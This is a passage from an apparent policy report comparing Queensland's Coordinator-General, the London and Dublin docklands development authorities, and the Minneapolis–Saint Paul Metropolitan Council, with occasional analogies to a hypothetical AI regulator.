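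The office also has influence through its advice on funding. When a local body asks the state treasury for funds or a loan guarantee, the application goes to the Coordinator-General, who compares the project with the rest of the program and advises the Treasurer. The act requires the government to give that advice due weight. A council that dislikes the plan may therefore follow it without receiving a direction.

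### Works regulations

A program of works needs one approval for a whole schedule. A works regulation deals with particular projects, and its use is easier to see. The office currently lists 19 project reports, covering work such as a weir, two water pipelines, a performing arts venue, and surveys for a pumped hydroelectric scheme.

Suppose two councils need a shared pipeline and neither wants to build it. The Coordinator-General recommends the project to the minister. If the minister agrees, the recommendation goes to the Governor in Council. A regulation then directs one council to build the pipeline and divides the cost between the two. The minister can set dates for starting and finishing. Under the act, the pipeline counts as one of the council's own functions, so the council cannot argue that it has no legal power to build it or borrow for it.

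If the council still does nothing, the Coordinator-General reports the default. The Governor in Council then gives the council at least 21 days' notice that the Coordinator-General will take over. The council can object in writing, and the Governor in Council may order a hearing with the powers of a commission of inquiry, but the Governor in Council decides how much weight to give the findings. A second regulation then authorises the Coordinator-General to build the pipeline as the council's agent, borrowing money if necessary.

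The council pays for all of this. If it refuses to pay, the Treasurer can file a certificate of the debt in the Supreme Court and enforce it like a judgment. This step-in power is well designed because a body that refuses to act loses control of the project and still has to pay for it. An AI authority that ran a safety test for an unwilling developer could recover the cost in the same way.

The act also lets the Governor in Council order a local body to postpone its works for a fixed period, on the Coordinator-General's recommendation and with the minister's approval. The reasons for such an order are economic, such as keeping building work steady across the state, but its form is very close to that of a pacing order.

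### Progression notices, notices to decide and step-in notices

The office can also intervene when another public body is considering a permit. The minister must first declare the development a "prescribed project", usually because it is economically or socially important. For a project worth $50 million or less, the minister must give the councils concerned at least 10 business days to comment. The declaration lasts two years unless it sets a later end date, and the minister can extend it by up to the length of the original period.

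The Coordinator-General then has three kinds of notice to choose from:

| Notice | What it does | Approval | Time limits | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression notice | Makes a body finish the administrative steps in an assessment | Coordinator-General alone | Date set in the notice | Usual rights remain |
| Notice to decide | Makes a body reach a decision | Coordinator-General alone | At least 20 business days, or the normal decision period if that is shorter | Usual rights remain |
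| Step-in notice | Makes the Coordinator-General the decision-maker | Minister must approve | Before the decision; or within 10 business days after an appeal starts or, if nobody appeals, after the time for appealing ends | No appeal |

A notice to decide sets a deadline for the council's decision, and the council can comply by refusing the project. A step-in notice lets the Coordinator-General decide instead. If the council has already decided, its decision loses effect and any appeal against it ends. The Coordinator-General can confirm the decision, amend it or replace it with the opposite one. The council can still give advice, and if it recommends an infrastructure condition that it could have imposed itself, the Coordinator-General must include that condition unless the minister directs otherwise.

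The Queensland Government's 2021 fact sheet *Prescribed projects* explains that the Coordinator-General cannot send these notices about decisions that belong to another Queensland minister, the federal government or a court. The Coordinator-General therefore cannot use a notice to hurry a court, although a step-in notice can end a case the court is hearing.

The Coordinator-General must give reasons for a step-in decision, and the minister must table a report in the state parliament within 14 sitting days. Members can criticise the decision, but the act gives them no vote on it. They can vote to disallow works regulations, as they can any regulation, but the parliament has only one chamber and the government usually controls it.

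### Hummock Hill Island

Queensland used the step-in power in 2018 for a $1.2 billion resort on Hummock Hill Island, near the industrial city of Gladstone. The developer, Eaton Place, had pursued the idea since 2005. It planned up to 2,500 residential units, including 770 permanent homes, plus a golf course and a bridge to the mainland. Gladstone Regional Council refused permission in May 2018, partly because it thought the resort too big and unnecessary, according to The New Daily's *Hummock Hill Island development approved after Queensland government intervention* (2018). Eaton Place appealed to the Planning and Environment Court and asked the Coordinator-General to step in.

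Cameron Dick, then the minister, approved the step-in that June. He argued in the Queensland Government's *Second chance for Hummock Hill Island resort proposal* (2018) that the council and the developer could be in court for three to four years, whereas the Coordinator-General would need only months. The Coordinator-General approved the resort on 5 November, about 20 weeks after Dick's announcement.

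The approval had 45 conditions, including one that required construction to begin in 2020. The Queensland Government's *$1.2 billion Hummock Hill Island project approved* (2018) stresses that the conditions included 23 of the council's 26 recommendations. The other three mattered to local taxpayers. Council News' *Hummock Hill project approved by State Government* (2018) reports that the council had wanted the whole resort under a community title agreement, with the developer permanently paying to maintain its infrastructure and keeping ownership of all public areas. The government promised that the developer would provide the infrastructure at no cost to ratepayers, but infrastructure such as bridges needs repairs long after it is built.

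The bridge has not become a problem because no construction followed. In June 2025 the Queensland Science Network (2025), which opposes the project, reported that a Google Maps image from that year showed no sign of development. Ministers had meanwhile kept the prescribed-project declaration in force. Dick extended it to November 2020 in the Queensland Government Gazette's *Extension of a Prescribed Project Declaration* (2019), and his successors extended it in Gazette notices of September 2020, October 2022 and June 2023, the last time until 30 June 2025. An expiry date that a minister can extend is a much weaker limit than a sunset clause, which only a vote of the legislature can extend.

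If Dick's estimate of the court case was sound, the step-in saved two and a half to three and a half years on the decision, but no time on the resort itself. The New Daily noted on the day of the approval that the project was not fully financed, and the council had already doubted that the island could get the roads, water and sewerage it needed. Quicker permission could not solve either problem. The pandemic, which closed Australia's borders in the year construction was due to start, is another plausible reason for the failure.

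The council was also a late and fairly small part of the delay. The Queensland Coordinator-General's *Hummock Hill Island Development* dates the start of the state's own environmental assessment to November 2006 and the final report to February 2011. The assessment therefore took just over four years, longer than the court case Dick wanted to avoid, though some of that time went on the developer's own studies. Federal environmental approval did not come until November 2015.

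The case provides little evidence about environmental protection, because no working resort has had to comply with the conditions. It provides clearer evidence about local consent. The Coordinator-General listened to the council on most of the details but overrode it on whether the resort should exist, and residents who agreed with the council could not appeal. Gladstone's council kept its powers over every other application, whereas parliaments elsewhere have taken planning powers away from elected councils altogether.

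The New Daily also reported that this was the state's first use of the step-in power in four years. Supporters could argue that even a rarely used power may save a great deal of time, because councils decide faster when they know the Coordinator-General might intervene. It is equally possible that most councils were never slow enough to need it. Counting the notices cannot show which explanation is right. That would require comparing similar projects inside and outside the scheme, measuring both the time to approval and the time to opening.

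### The 2026 changes

Bleijie's government introduced a bill in June 2026 to strengthen these powers, mainly for mines that produce critical minerals. A parliamentary committee recommended that it pass unchanged, according to Sparke Helmore's *Fast track, hard stop* (2026). The government then made 12 amendments, and parliament passed the bill on 26 August. It became law on 3 September as the Queensland Government's *State Development and Public Works Organisation (Critical Minerals) and Other Legislation Amendment* (2026).

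The new law lets the minister declare a prescribed project a "state strategic project" if he considers it critical, essential or a high priority for the state, whether or not it involves minerals. The amendments exclude most solar, wind and battery projects that need a social impact assessment, as well as data centres used for research or business. Mondaq's *Amendments To Facilitate Project Delivery In Queensland* (2026) reports that the government wanted time to write proper planning rules for data centres. A company that wanted to train AI models in Queensland would therefore have to get its permits in the ordinary way.

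For a strategic project, the minister can send a "state significance notice" to the body that is considering a permit. That body must take account of the matters he lists, tell him what it proposes to decide, and consider his advice if he replies within 15 business days. It doesn't have to follow the advice. But an objector cannot then appeal against an approval on its merits, while the applicant can still appeal, so a council that wants to avoid an appeal may have a reason to approve the project.

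The government can also make a "modification order", a regulation that suspends or changes parts of other acts for one strategic project. An order cannot remove the need for major permits, such as an environmental authority, but it can change the criteria for granting them. It also cannot affect laws that protect the rights of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Western Australia created its own coordinator general in a 2025 act and also allows modification orders, but there the premier must approve each one and only about 40 named acts can be changed, according to National Law Review's *Western Australia*. People there can at least see in advance which laws the government might suspend.

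People can seek ordinary judicial review of a step-in decision about a prescribed project, but the act removes most of that review if the project is strategic. It cannot remove all of it, because Australia's High Court held in *Kirk* (2010) that a state parliament may not take away its supreme court's power to correct decisions that go beyond an official's legal authority.

The act's rules on prescribed projects give the minister no general power to cancel a Coordinator-General's decision. They do let the minister refuse a step-in before it begins, or tell the Coordinator-General to leave out a condition that a council wants. A June news agency report, carried in RenewEconomy's *Sea of oil*, went further, stating that Bleijie would be able to overrule the Coordinator-General.

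The minister has more explicit control over "infrastructure coordination plans", which the 2026 law redesigned. These plans set out how mining companies and public bodies will provide the railways, power lines and housing that a large resources project needs. The minister decides whether the Coordinator-General should write a plan, can order changes to the draft, and can stop work on the plan before it is made. He can also take over related planning applications and decide them himself, with no appeal on the merits. So the report was right that the minister has more power than the Coordinator-General, though "overrule" is too strong a word for most of what he can do.

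The redesigned plan is the closest thing in the act to a shared plan for several private companies. It names its parties and can assign steps to each of them, and those who receive the draft have at least 20 business days to comment. Under the old rules, everyone named in a plan had to comply with it, but parties to a new plan only have to take "reasonable steps" to comply. A company that missed a deadline could argue that it had tried, and an AI developer would surely argue the same about a safety deadline.

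Opinion on the bill was divided. The Primary Industries and Resources Committee's *Inquiry into the State Development and Public Works Organisation (Critical Minerals)* (2026) found that industry groups generally favoured less duplication and delay, though many also wanted clear criteria and open decisions. Environmental groups and landholders feared weaker assessments and fewer rights to appeal. The Environmental Defenders Office's *Submission to the Primary Industries and Resources Committee* (2026) said there had been too little time to comment on the whole bill. Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and State strategic projects legislation* (2026) reports that the late amendments added protections for prime agricultural land, so some of the critics' concerns evidently reached the government.

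Bleijie said that the law was "about getting stuff done" and that one use for it would be oil exploration in the Taroom Trough, a large basin in southern Queensland. Ellen Roberts of Lock the Gate Alliance, which campaigns for farmers and against new gas fields, replied that the oil lies more than three kilometres down and that no fast track would remove the years of work or the financial risk. Her objection fits what happened at Hummock Hill, where permission was not the obstacle. The Coordinator-General's list of works already includes a development plan for the Trough.

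## The docklands authorities of London and Dublin

In 1981 the British government took planning control of about eight and a half square miles of east London from three elected councils, Tower Hamlets, Newham and Southwark. Developers there had to get planning permission from the London Docklands Development Corporation, whose board the government appointed. In 1997 Ireland created a similar body with a wider role, the Dublin Docklands Development Authority. It wrote planning schemes, certified that other people's buildings complied with them, and bought land itself. The London corporation closed in 1998 with a new business district half built. The Dublin authority lost €52.1 million on a single site, and the Irish government abolished it.

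### The 1980 act

London's upstream docks shut one after another between 1967 and 1981, as shipping moved to container ports. The Port of London Authority had been the area's main landowner and largest employer since 1908, according to Hatton's *The PLA factor*. Together with the railways, the utilities and the councils, it held about 80% of the land. A joint committee of councils drew up a strategic plan in the 1970s but struggled to get the land it needed, and by 1979 the plan was behind its targets.

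Michael Heseltine, the environment secretary in the new Conservative government, argued that the docks needed a "single-minded determination" that councils could not supply, because they had so much else to do. The Local Government, Planning and Land Act 1980 put his argument into law by letting the Secretary of State designate an "urban development area" in the national interest and set up an urban development corporation to regenerate it. The three boroughs objected, and a House of Lords committee heard their case before the corporation could start work.

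The Secretary of State chooses every member of such a corporation: a chairman, a deputy and between five and eleven others. He must consider the value of local knowledge and consult the councils about people who have it, but no council is entitled to a seat. The London corporation's first chairman, Nigel Broakes, was head of the Trafalgar House group. Kochan, a critic of the corporation, complained that most of the board came from private companies, that it met in private and that it answered only to the minister. The last complaint is slightly overstated, since courts could review the corporation's decisions and Parliament's auditors examined its work, but residents could not vote anyone off the board.

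The act also dealt with the problem that had defeated the joint committee by letting the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, transfer land from a public body to the corporation by order. A council that wanted to keep a disused dock for council housing could not refuse the transfer. It received compensation, and the corporation could then sell the site to a private housebuilder. Private owners had more protection, because the corporation had to negotiate with them or use compulsory purchase.

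Unlike Queensland's Coordinator-General, who tells other public bodies what to build, the London corporation seldom needed to direct them, because it had taken over their land and their decisions. It had a broad objective of regenerating its area but no duty to produce a binding plan, so it had less of a shared plan than the councils it replaced.

### Two planning authorities for the same streets

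The boroughs lost the power to decide planning applications but still wrote the local plans. If a borough's plan reserved a riverside site for factories and council flats, and a company applied to build offices there, the corporation had to take the plan into account but could still approve the offices. The corporation could decide such applications without first putting a plan of its own through a public inquiry.

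The most open conflict was in Southwark, where the council wrote a plan for the north of the borough that favoured council housing and industrial jobs. The corporation objected, and the Secretary of State, who had appointed the corporation's board, rejected the plan. By then Southwark had lost the power to make decisions and its say over the policy behind them, and for much of the decade it refused to work with the corporation.

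The corporation relied instead on informal planning frameworks that it could revise as developers' interests changed. Its supporters could fairly point out that the joint committee had consulted thoroughly but got very little built. The corporation could also use this flexibility to accept the huge office scheme at Canary Wharf, which nobody had foreseen in 1981. But a resident who disliked a framework had no inspector to complain to, and a developer who bought land under one framework had no guarantee that the next would be the same.

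Even so, the corporation could not do everything alone, because the councils still ran housing and many other local services. The route of a new road, the Limehouse Link, went through council estates, so the corporation needed Tower Hamlets to rehouse several hundred households. In 1988 the two signed an agreement under which the corporation paid for housing and community projects. Newham had made its own bargain over the Royal Docks the year before. The councils thus recovered some influence, but six or seven years late and mainly where the corporation needed something they controlled. (A regional body that sets a plan and leaves councils in place to carry it out, as in Minneapolis–Saint Paul, depends on them from the start.)

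The arrangement ended in stages. The UK Government's *London Docklands Development Corporation (Planning Functions) Order 1997* (1997) removed the corporation's remaining role as planning authority, and Newham regained control of its part of the docks.

### What the money bought

The corporation received £1,859 million in government grant over its life, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. (The figure is printed as billions, an obvious slip.) An earlier answer, in Hansard (1995), credits it with £6,084 million of private investment and 709 hectares of reclaimed land. That is roughly £3.30 of private money for each pound of grant, though the private total ends more than two years before the grant total.

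The government had earlier reported a much better ratio of about ten to one, with £4 billion of private investment commitments against £396 million of grant (Hansard, 1988). But those commitments were only promises to build, and the property market crashed soon afterwards. The corporation also had to spend heavily on transport to make the promised offices usable.

The seven largest road schemes in London's Docklands cost about £430 million in total. The Limehouse Link, a tunnel little more than a mile long, accounted for £255 million of that. The first stretch of the Docklands Light Railway cost only £37.4 million. It opened in 1987 with short trains that could not carry the number of passengers Canary Wharf would bring, so the builders had to enlarge it within a few years. The extension east to Beckton cost £252 million.

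The public cost also went beyond grant. Hansard (1994) mentions that the corporations had income from their own receipts and from European funds. The receipts included money from selling land, much of which had belonged to other public bodies. These figures exclude the tax that the Treasury gave up to attract companies.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, examined the value for money of urban development corporations in *Department of the Environment* (1988). It later published a separate report on the Limehouse Link, *London Docklands Development Corporation*. In 1989 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the auditor's work, published a highly critical report on the corporations. The committee wanted the public to share the excess profits that developers made in regenerated areas, according to RICS's *Inner city corporations criticized* (1989).

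This was a sensible request. If a corporation sells a plot for £1 million, public money pays for a road beside it, and the buyer resells for £3 million, the buyer keeps a £2 million gain that the road partly created. A clause giving the public half the gain would return £1 million. The clause might also reduce what buyers offered for the plot, which matters when a corporation is trying to attract the first few companies to a derelict dock.

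### Who got the jobs and homes

By late 1995 the government had counted 63,025 jobs created in Docklands. This figure is gross, so it includes jobs that moved from elsewhere and jobs that would have come anyway. Many of the early moves were by newspapers leaving Fleet Street for new plants a few miles east, which added jobs to the Docklands total but not to London's. Hansard (1989) is clearer about this than most sources, since it records the minister speaking of 20,000 jobs "created or attracted".

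The difference could be very large. If a fifth of the 63,025 jobs would have come without the corporation, and half of the rest had moved from other parts of London, the city's net gain would be about 25,000 jobs. Those proportions are invented but not extreme, and calculating a net figure requires an estimate of the actual proportions.

*Urban regeneration in London Docklands*, a 1988 review of the corporation's first five years, found no significant effect yet on the number of local jobs, because existing industries kept shrinking and firms came under pressure to relocate. Local unemployment had continued to rise. The review predicted that even Canary Wharf would help local people very little, because employers recruited in ways that rarely reached them.

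The House of Commons Employment Committee reached a similar judgement the same year, holding that a corporation could not count as a success if it regenerated land and buildings but bypassed the local community. Simon Hughes, the MP for part of the docks, cited the committee's report and pressed ministers to reverse local job losses (Hansard, 1988).

Both studies came before Canary Wharf opened in 1991, so they could not settle the matter. According to the 1998 answer, unemployment among Docklands residents fell from 17.8% in July 1981 to 7.2% in December 1997. But over the same period the population rose from 39,429 to 81,231, while the number of unemployed residents fell only from 3,533 to 2,883.

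The two unemployment rates imply a labour force of about 19,800 in 1981 and 40,000 in 1997. If the number of people out of work had stayed at 3,533, the larger labour force would have cut the rate to 8.8%. Growth in the labour force therefore accounts for about 85% of the fall in the rate, and most of that growth probably came from people moving in. Some of the original residents surely found work too, but the counts do not track individuals. The counts are also estimates, because the area had no official unemployment rate, as a minister had admitted in Hansard ten years earlier.

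Developers and housing associations built about 24,000 homes while the corporation operated, mostly for sale, in an area where most households had rented from the council. People who could buy early did very well. Tenants got better shops and transport, and some got improved flats, but their grown-up children could seldom afford to buy nearby.

### Tax relief, the property cycle and the Jubilee line

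The *Local Government, Planning and Land Act 1980* (Education in the UK, 1980) covers urban development corporations in Part XVI and a second experiment, enterprise zones, in Part XVIII. The government made a large part of the Isle of Dogs an enterprise zone in 1982. For ten years, companies there paid no local property tax on business premises and could set the whole cost of a new commercial building against their taxable profits immediately. With corporation tax at 35%, a company with enough profit could save £35 million in tax on a £100 million office block in the zone, but got no such relief on one outside it.

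According to the Survey of London's *Modern Docklands* (1994), no other part of London changed faster or more radically in the 1980s and early 1990s than the Isle of Dogs. The corporation and the tax relief both operated there, so the change is poor evidence for the effect of either alone. The Royal Docks offer a partial test because they had the same corporation and planning powers but no enterprise zone. Much of their land was still empty when the corporation closed. But they are also further from the City of London, which would have put off banks anyway.

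The development of London's Docklands also depended on the office market. Deregulation of the City in 1986 created a sudden demand for big trading floors, which could not easily be built in its old streets. After office rents collapsed, Olympia & York, the Canadian company building Canary Wharf, went into administration in May 1992. The corporation had the same powers in 1992 as in 1987, so those powers can hardly explain both the growth and the collapse.

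The Jubilee line, a full-sized underground railway, reached Canary Wharf only in 1999. The corporation deserves credit for the land and roads that made the district possible, but growth after 1999 depended at least as much on the new line. According to Hansard, the government published its own evaluation, *Regenerating London Docklands*, in June 1998. The corporation had stopped operating by then, so the findings could help the designers of later bodies but came too late for the people who had dealt with the corporation.

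### Section 25 in Dublin

The Dublin authority took over in 1997 from a smaller body that had redeveloped the Custom House Docks, and its area covered about 526 hectares. Local people were better represented in it than in London's corporation. The Minister for the Environment appointed a chairperson, a council of 25 other members and an executive board of seven other directors. The Irish Statute Book's *Dublin Docklands Development Authority Act, 1997* (1997) required the council to include five Dublin city councillors, the city manager or one of his officials, and eight people chosen from candidates nominated by development, community and professional organisations.

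The council adopted the master plan for the docklands, while the much smaller executive board made the land deals and issued the certificates. The minister could remove a member of either body for ill health or misbehaviour, or whenever removal seemed desirable for the body's effectiveness. He had to give both houses of parliament written reasons, though a British minister dismissing a member of the London corporation did not have to do this.

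Section 25 of the act provided a faster alternative to ordinary planning permission. The minister first named an area, with the approval of both houses. The authority then drafted a planning scheme for the area, which set out permitted uses, maximum building heights, external finishes, roads and amenities. It had to consult the city council and hear from the public. The minister considered any objections from the council and could change the scheme before approving it.

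After that, a developer needed only a certificate from the authority confirming that a building was consistent with the scheme. The certificate made the building "exempted development", so it needed no planning permission and neighbours could not bring a planning appeal. Under the text in the Irish Statute Book, the authority's own buildings were exempt without a certificate if they were consistent with the scheme. In the Irish parliament, the minister described his role in approving schemes (Oireachtas, 2008), but the act gave him no role in deciding on certificates.

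Dublin City Council kept all its ordinary planning powers, so a developer could choose whether to apply to the council or the docklands authority. The council did not have to follow the authority's scheme when deciding applications. The council also had to enforce the conditions in the authority's certificates, because the authority had no power to do so. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Dublin Docklands Development Authority* (2012), planning schemes eventually covered 119 hectares, less than a quarter of the docklands.

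### The North Wall Quay ruling

North Quay Investments wanted to build three office blocks on the north bank of the Liffey, one of them a headquarters for Anglo Irish Bank. It applied to the city council in December 2006. The authority sent the council its observations, and the council rejected the applications. In May 2007 the company asked the authority for a certificate instead.

On 31 May, before the authority had decided on the application, one of its directors signed an agreement with the company. The company would give some land for public open space, free of charge, if it received the certificate, and in return the authority would recommend approval to its board. The agreement included a statement that the planning scheme would not permit such a development. The board learned of the agreement in June but did not receive a copy. It approved the application on 13 July, nine weeks after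 the company had submitted it.

Seán Dunne, a rival developer whose land the scheme enclosed on three sides, challenged the certificate in the High Court. The Irish Times' *Court quashes exemption status for €200m project* reports that Ms Justice Mary Finlay Geoghegan quashed it in October 2008, after building work had begun. She found that the agreement created a reasonable apprehension of bias because it tied the authority's decision to land that the authority would receive.

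She also found that the buildings broke the scheme's rules on height and commercial use. The authority had tried to fix this with 22 conditions requiring later changes, but the act let it certify only a development that was already consistent with the scheme. The authority had also given Dunne no chance to comment, although the decision plainly affected his property. The judge compared the planning scheme to a contract between the authority and at least the area's property owners. She regretted that the act had set no procedure for certificates.

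In its defence, the authority said that agreements of this kind were a well-known practice and a practical necessity. The public would also have gained an open space. But a developer with no spare land to offer could not have made the same bargain, and the authority had a reason to overlook a breach of its own scheme. The certificate covered 51,300 square metres of commercial space, more than a third of what the authority permitted that year.

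From December 2008 the authority followed new procedures that gave neighbours a hearing, and a later review found the procedures satisfactory. The authority had decided 54 more applications by early 2012. The court had corrected the fault in the certificates only because a wealthy competitor was willing to sue.

### Why a planning authority bought land

The authority's conflicts of interest came largely from how the state funded it. Ireland expected it to support itself and gave it no regular grant. The first master plan projected €2 billion of investment over 15 years, with €1.6 billion from private companies and €127 million from ordinary public spending. The authority was to find the remaining €273 million or so by reinvesting its profits from development, which it could hardly make without dealing in land.

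The authority's finances tightened when the European Commission objected to some of the area's tax incentives, which ended in 2003. The government let the authority borrow €32 million to cover the shortfall. None of this seemed reckless during the boom. The authority estimated that the docklands had attracted more than €5 billion of public and private investment by 2008, well over twice the original forecast, though tax relief and a national property bubble must explain much of it.

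The Irish Glass Bottle site, ten hectares of industrial land on the Poolbeg peninsula, came up for sale in 2006. The authority's executives gave the board several reasons to join a bid. They said a private buyer might leave the land empty, as had happened next door after the authority lost a tender in 1998. They also said owning part of the site would help the authority secure the social and cultural elements that developers usually resisted. It would also bring 26% of the profits and an "added impetus" to write a planning scheme for Poolbeg.

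That last reason should have worried the board, because a landowner gains when a plan allows more building. In 2005 an independent valuer had valued the site at €240 million, assuming two square metres of floor space for every square metre of land. The authority's own appraisal that year was €303 million, assuming three. If the whole difference came from the extra floor space, a scheme allowing the denser development would have added €63 million to the site's value, including about €16 million to the authority's share.

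McDonald reports in *Docklands body's €75m punt on bottle site a disaster* that the stockbroker Davy used the authority's involvement as a selling point to investors. Davy's prospectus noted "fast-track planning powers, which guarantees the authority's ability to make things happen". "Guarantees" was wrong, because the minister still had to approve any scheme, but the claim shows how much the authority's business partners valued its planning role. An AI authority with a duty to promote the industry it restrained could face a milder version of the same problem.

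### Three weeks in October

The authority took 26% of a joint company, Becbay, with two private developers, Bernard McNamara's Donatex and Derek Quinlan's Mempal. The price rose quickly:

| Date | Figure | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2006 | €220 million | Value given to the minister's department |
| 20 October 2006 | €375 million | Board's limit for the bid |
| 24 October 2006 | €411 million | Bid the board approved, with leave for McNamara to go up to €437 million |
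| October 2006 | €412 million | Becbay's actual offer |
| January 2011 | €45 million | Valuation after the crash |

The board had heard on 3 October that bids might reach €400 million, nine days before the authority gave the department the much lower figure. The board also knew that the market was "over-heated", but it went ahead without a new independent valuation. The Comptroller and Auditor General found that it had largely relied on Donatex's view of the site's value. The minister approved the joint venture and agreed to let the authority borrow up to its legal limit of €127 million. His department had been satisfied that the authority could service the debt, but the auditor found no evidence that officials had formally analysed whether it could.

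Taxes and fees brought the cost of the site to €431 million. The authority thought it had limited its commitment to €35 million. Its agreement with the other shareholders capped its liability for interest at two years' worth, but the loan agreements it then signed with the banks had no such limit. By the end of 2010 it was exposed to €81.9 million. A settlement with the National Asset Management Agency, which had taken over the banks' bad property loans, reduced the final cost to €52.1 million.

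The planning scheme that was supposed to make the site valuable never took effect. The authority finished a draft in December 2008, but consultants it hired to review the work found that the process had not been fair or transparent. The scheme was still under revision in 2012, according to the auditor's report that year.

### The shared directors

Lar Bradshaw, the authority's chairman, was also a director of Anglo Irish Bank. Seán FitzPatrick, the bank's chairman, and Declan McCourt, a director of Bank of Ireland, both sat on the authority's executive board. On 24 October 2006 the board heard that Donatex was negotiating loans with both banks. The three men declared their positions, and the board concluded that there was no material conflict over buying the site, because it had made the main decision before the two banks came into the discussion.

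On 2 November each of them left the room while the others decided on his own bank's loan. Lawyers later advised that the board had followed its code of conduct and that leaving the room went beyond what it required. But Bradshaw had gone on to sign the guarantees to Anglo Irish on the authority's behalf, and a better code would have required someone else to sign them.

The auditor argued more broadly that a state body takes on this risk whenever it fills its board with people from the business it regulates. The minister chose directors for their knowledge of property and finance, and in a city as small as Dublin they were likely to have dealings with the authority's customers. A civil servant responsible for overseeing the authority also sat on its board, so one of the people who might have questioned the purchase on the minister's behalf also had a duty to the purchaser. The department later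 gave the oversight role and the board seat to different officials.

Smith, in *PAC doing a Mahon/Dunlop*, argues that the Glass Bottle site has had too much attention and that the authority handled conflicts of interest much worse on other schemes. The North Wall Quay case gives this some support. The building's future occupant was a bank, two of whose directors sat on the authority's board, although the judge based the finding of bias on the land agreement.

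### The audit and the abolition

Nobody outside the authority and its department had been in a good position to see all this. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies for the Irish parliament, was not responsible for the authority's accounts until the financial year 2010. A bill debated in December 2009 would have given him that role and made the chief executive answer to the parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The minister preferred to wait for reviews of the authority's governance, according to Oireachtas (2010).

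The audit appeared in February 2012. McGee, in *Minister to wind up docklands authority*, reports that the environment minister, Phil Hogan, responded to its "damning findings" by announcing that he would abolish the authority, though he praised the improvements it had made under a new chairwoman, Niamh Brennan. He expected the winding-up to take 18 months, but parliament did not pass the *Dublin Docklands Development Authority (Dissolution) Act 2015* (Irish Statute Book, 2015) until three years later. The Act allowed the authority's functions to be transferred to the city council, and the authority ceased to exist on 1 March 2016.

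Some of those involved dispute this history. Paul Maloney, the chief executive at the time of the purchase, said that Brennan's reports had contained serious accusations "which have since been withdrawn or discredited", according to TheJournal.ie's *Former Dublin docklands boss defends record and slams 'grievous accusations'*. The Public Accounts Committee later accepted that the authority had not tried to mislead the minister and that the figure of €220 million was a staff member's mistake. RTÉ's *PAC clarifies position on Irish Glass Bottle site in letter* adds that the committee believed the state as a whole made no loss, because the publicly owned Dublin Port Company gained more from the sale than the authority lost.

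The port company's third of the price was about €137 million, so the committee's sum is correct but incomplete. Becbay had borrowed €291 million to buy the site, at first from Anglo Irish, which the state nationalised in 2009. By 2011 the land was worth €246 million less than that loan, and taxpayers were backing the bank. According to RTÉ, the authority also lost money on three sites in the North Lotts, which it bought for €59 million and passed to the state's bad-loan agency for €8 million.

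Dublin kept the fast track in what are now called strategic development zones. There, the city council must grant permission for a development that fits the planning scheme and refuse one that does not, and nobody can appeal to the national planning board. Dublin City Council's *Strategic Development Zones* says that anyone may comment on an application within five weeks. Two of the three zones cover former docklands, one of them in Poolbeg. Dublin could evidently keep the speed of section 25 without an appointed board that invested in the sites it planned.

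### Development corporations in England now

The 1980 act remains in force, so English ministers can still create a body much like the London corporation. The Secretary of State still appoints the whole board. The *New Towns Act 1981* (1981) requires the Secretary of State to consult the councils concerned before designating a site for a new town, but the councils have no veto. The test is whether the new town is expedient in the national interest.

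Councils have more control if a new town is "locally led", because an oversight authority made up of one or more councils takes over many of the minister's functions. The rules reproduced by Braintree District Council let this authority give directions to the corporation, approve its proposals and grant planning permission for them. This is better for local consent, but the councils that wanted the town also judge its plans, so promotion and approval are again close together.

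London has a third arrangement under the Localism Act 2011. The elected mayor can set up a development corporation after consulting the boroughs, unless two-thirds of the London Assembly votes against it. The mayor appoints the board, which must include at least one elected councillor from every borough affected. Neither the boroughs nor London's elected council had any such guarantee in 1981.

The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 widened development corporations' powers, especially to provide infrastructure, and required them to consider climate change and sustainable development. A minister can still create a corporation without local consent, and a council that objects can comment on the site and suggest board members but cannot stop the minister.

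## The Metropolitan Council of Minneapolis–Saint Paul

The Metropolitan Council plans for the seven counties around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, Minnesota. Every city and township there has to fit its plan to the Council's regional one, and the Council can stop a local plan from taking effect until the city changes it. The cities and townships keep their elected councils and control of zoning, whereas the London boroughs lost their planning decisions to an appointed corporation. Unlike Queensland's Coordinator-General, the Council has no general power to order public works.

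The state legislature created the Council in 1967. Hastily built septic systems were polluting suburban groundwater and the private bus network was struggling, according to Racket's *What's the Deal With the Met Council Anyway?* The suburbs of Minneapolis had turned against annexation, which Columbus and Charlotte used to deal with growth. At first the Council mostly drew up regional plans and reviewed plans made by others. A 1976 law made local governments submit long-range plans for the Council's approval at least once a decade. The Council has run the main bus and rail operator since 1994, and it treats the wastewater of 90% of the region's population.

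### Seventeen appointees

The governor appoints all 17 members of the Council, one from each of 16 districts and a chair for the whole region. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Metropolitan Council* (2025), a nominating committee of seven, three of them local elected officials, holds public meetings and proposes names for the district seats. The governor can appoint people who are not on its list, but the state Senate must consent to each appointment. Members' terms end with the governor's, and the governor can dismiss any of them at any time. Members cannot hold elected office, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State.

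The founders, most of them Republicans, considered direct elections and rejected them. Zack Taylor, a scholar of urban government quoted in Racket, explains that they wanted a state agency, accountable to all Minnesotans through the elected state government. They also doubted that local politicians on a board would put the region before their own towns.

The statute on reviewing local plans does not let the governor cancel the Council's decisions, but the governor can dismiss all 17 members and so has little need for that power.

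### From the census to a zoning map

Each planning cycle starts with the national census. According to Metropolitan Council's *Comprehensive Planning*, the Council's staff forecast population, households and jobs 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, and the Council updates its regional plan and its "system plans" for transport, water and parks to match. The Council then sends a "system statement" to each of 188 local jurisdictions (181 cities and townships and the seven counties). The statement explains how the regional plans affect that community and gives it three years to amend its own plan if necessary, according to Metropolitan Council's *System Statements*.

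The Council adopted the current regional plan, Imagine 2050, on 12 February 2025. It sent out the statements that September, and local plans are due by 31 December 2028. A community that disagrees with its statement can ask for a hearing, which usually takes no more than 120 days, according to the Metropolitan Council's *Implementation of Imagine 2050 in the Review of Local Comprehensive Plans* (2025).

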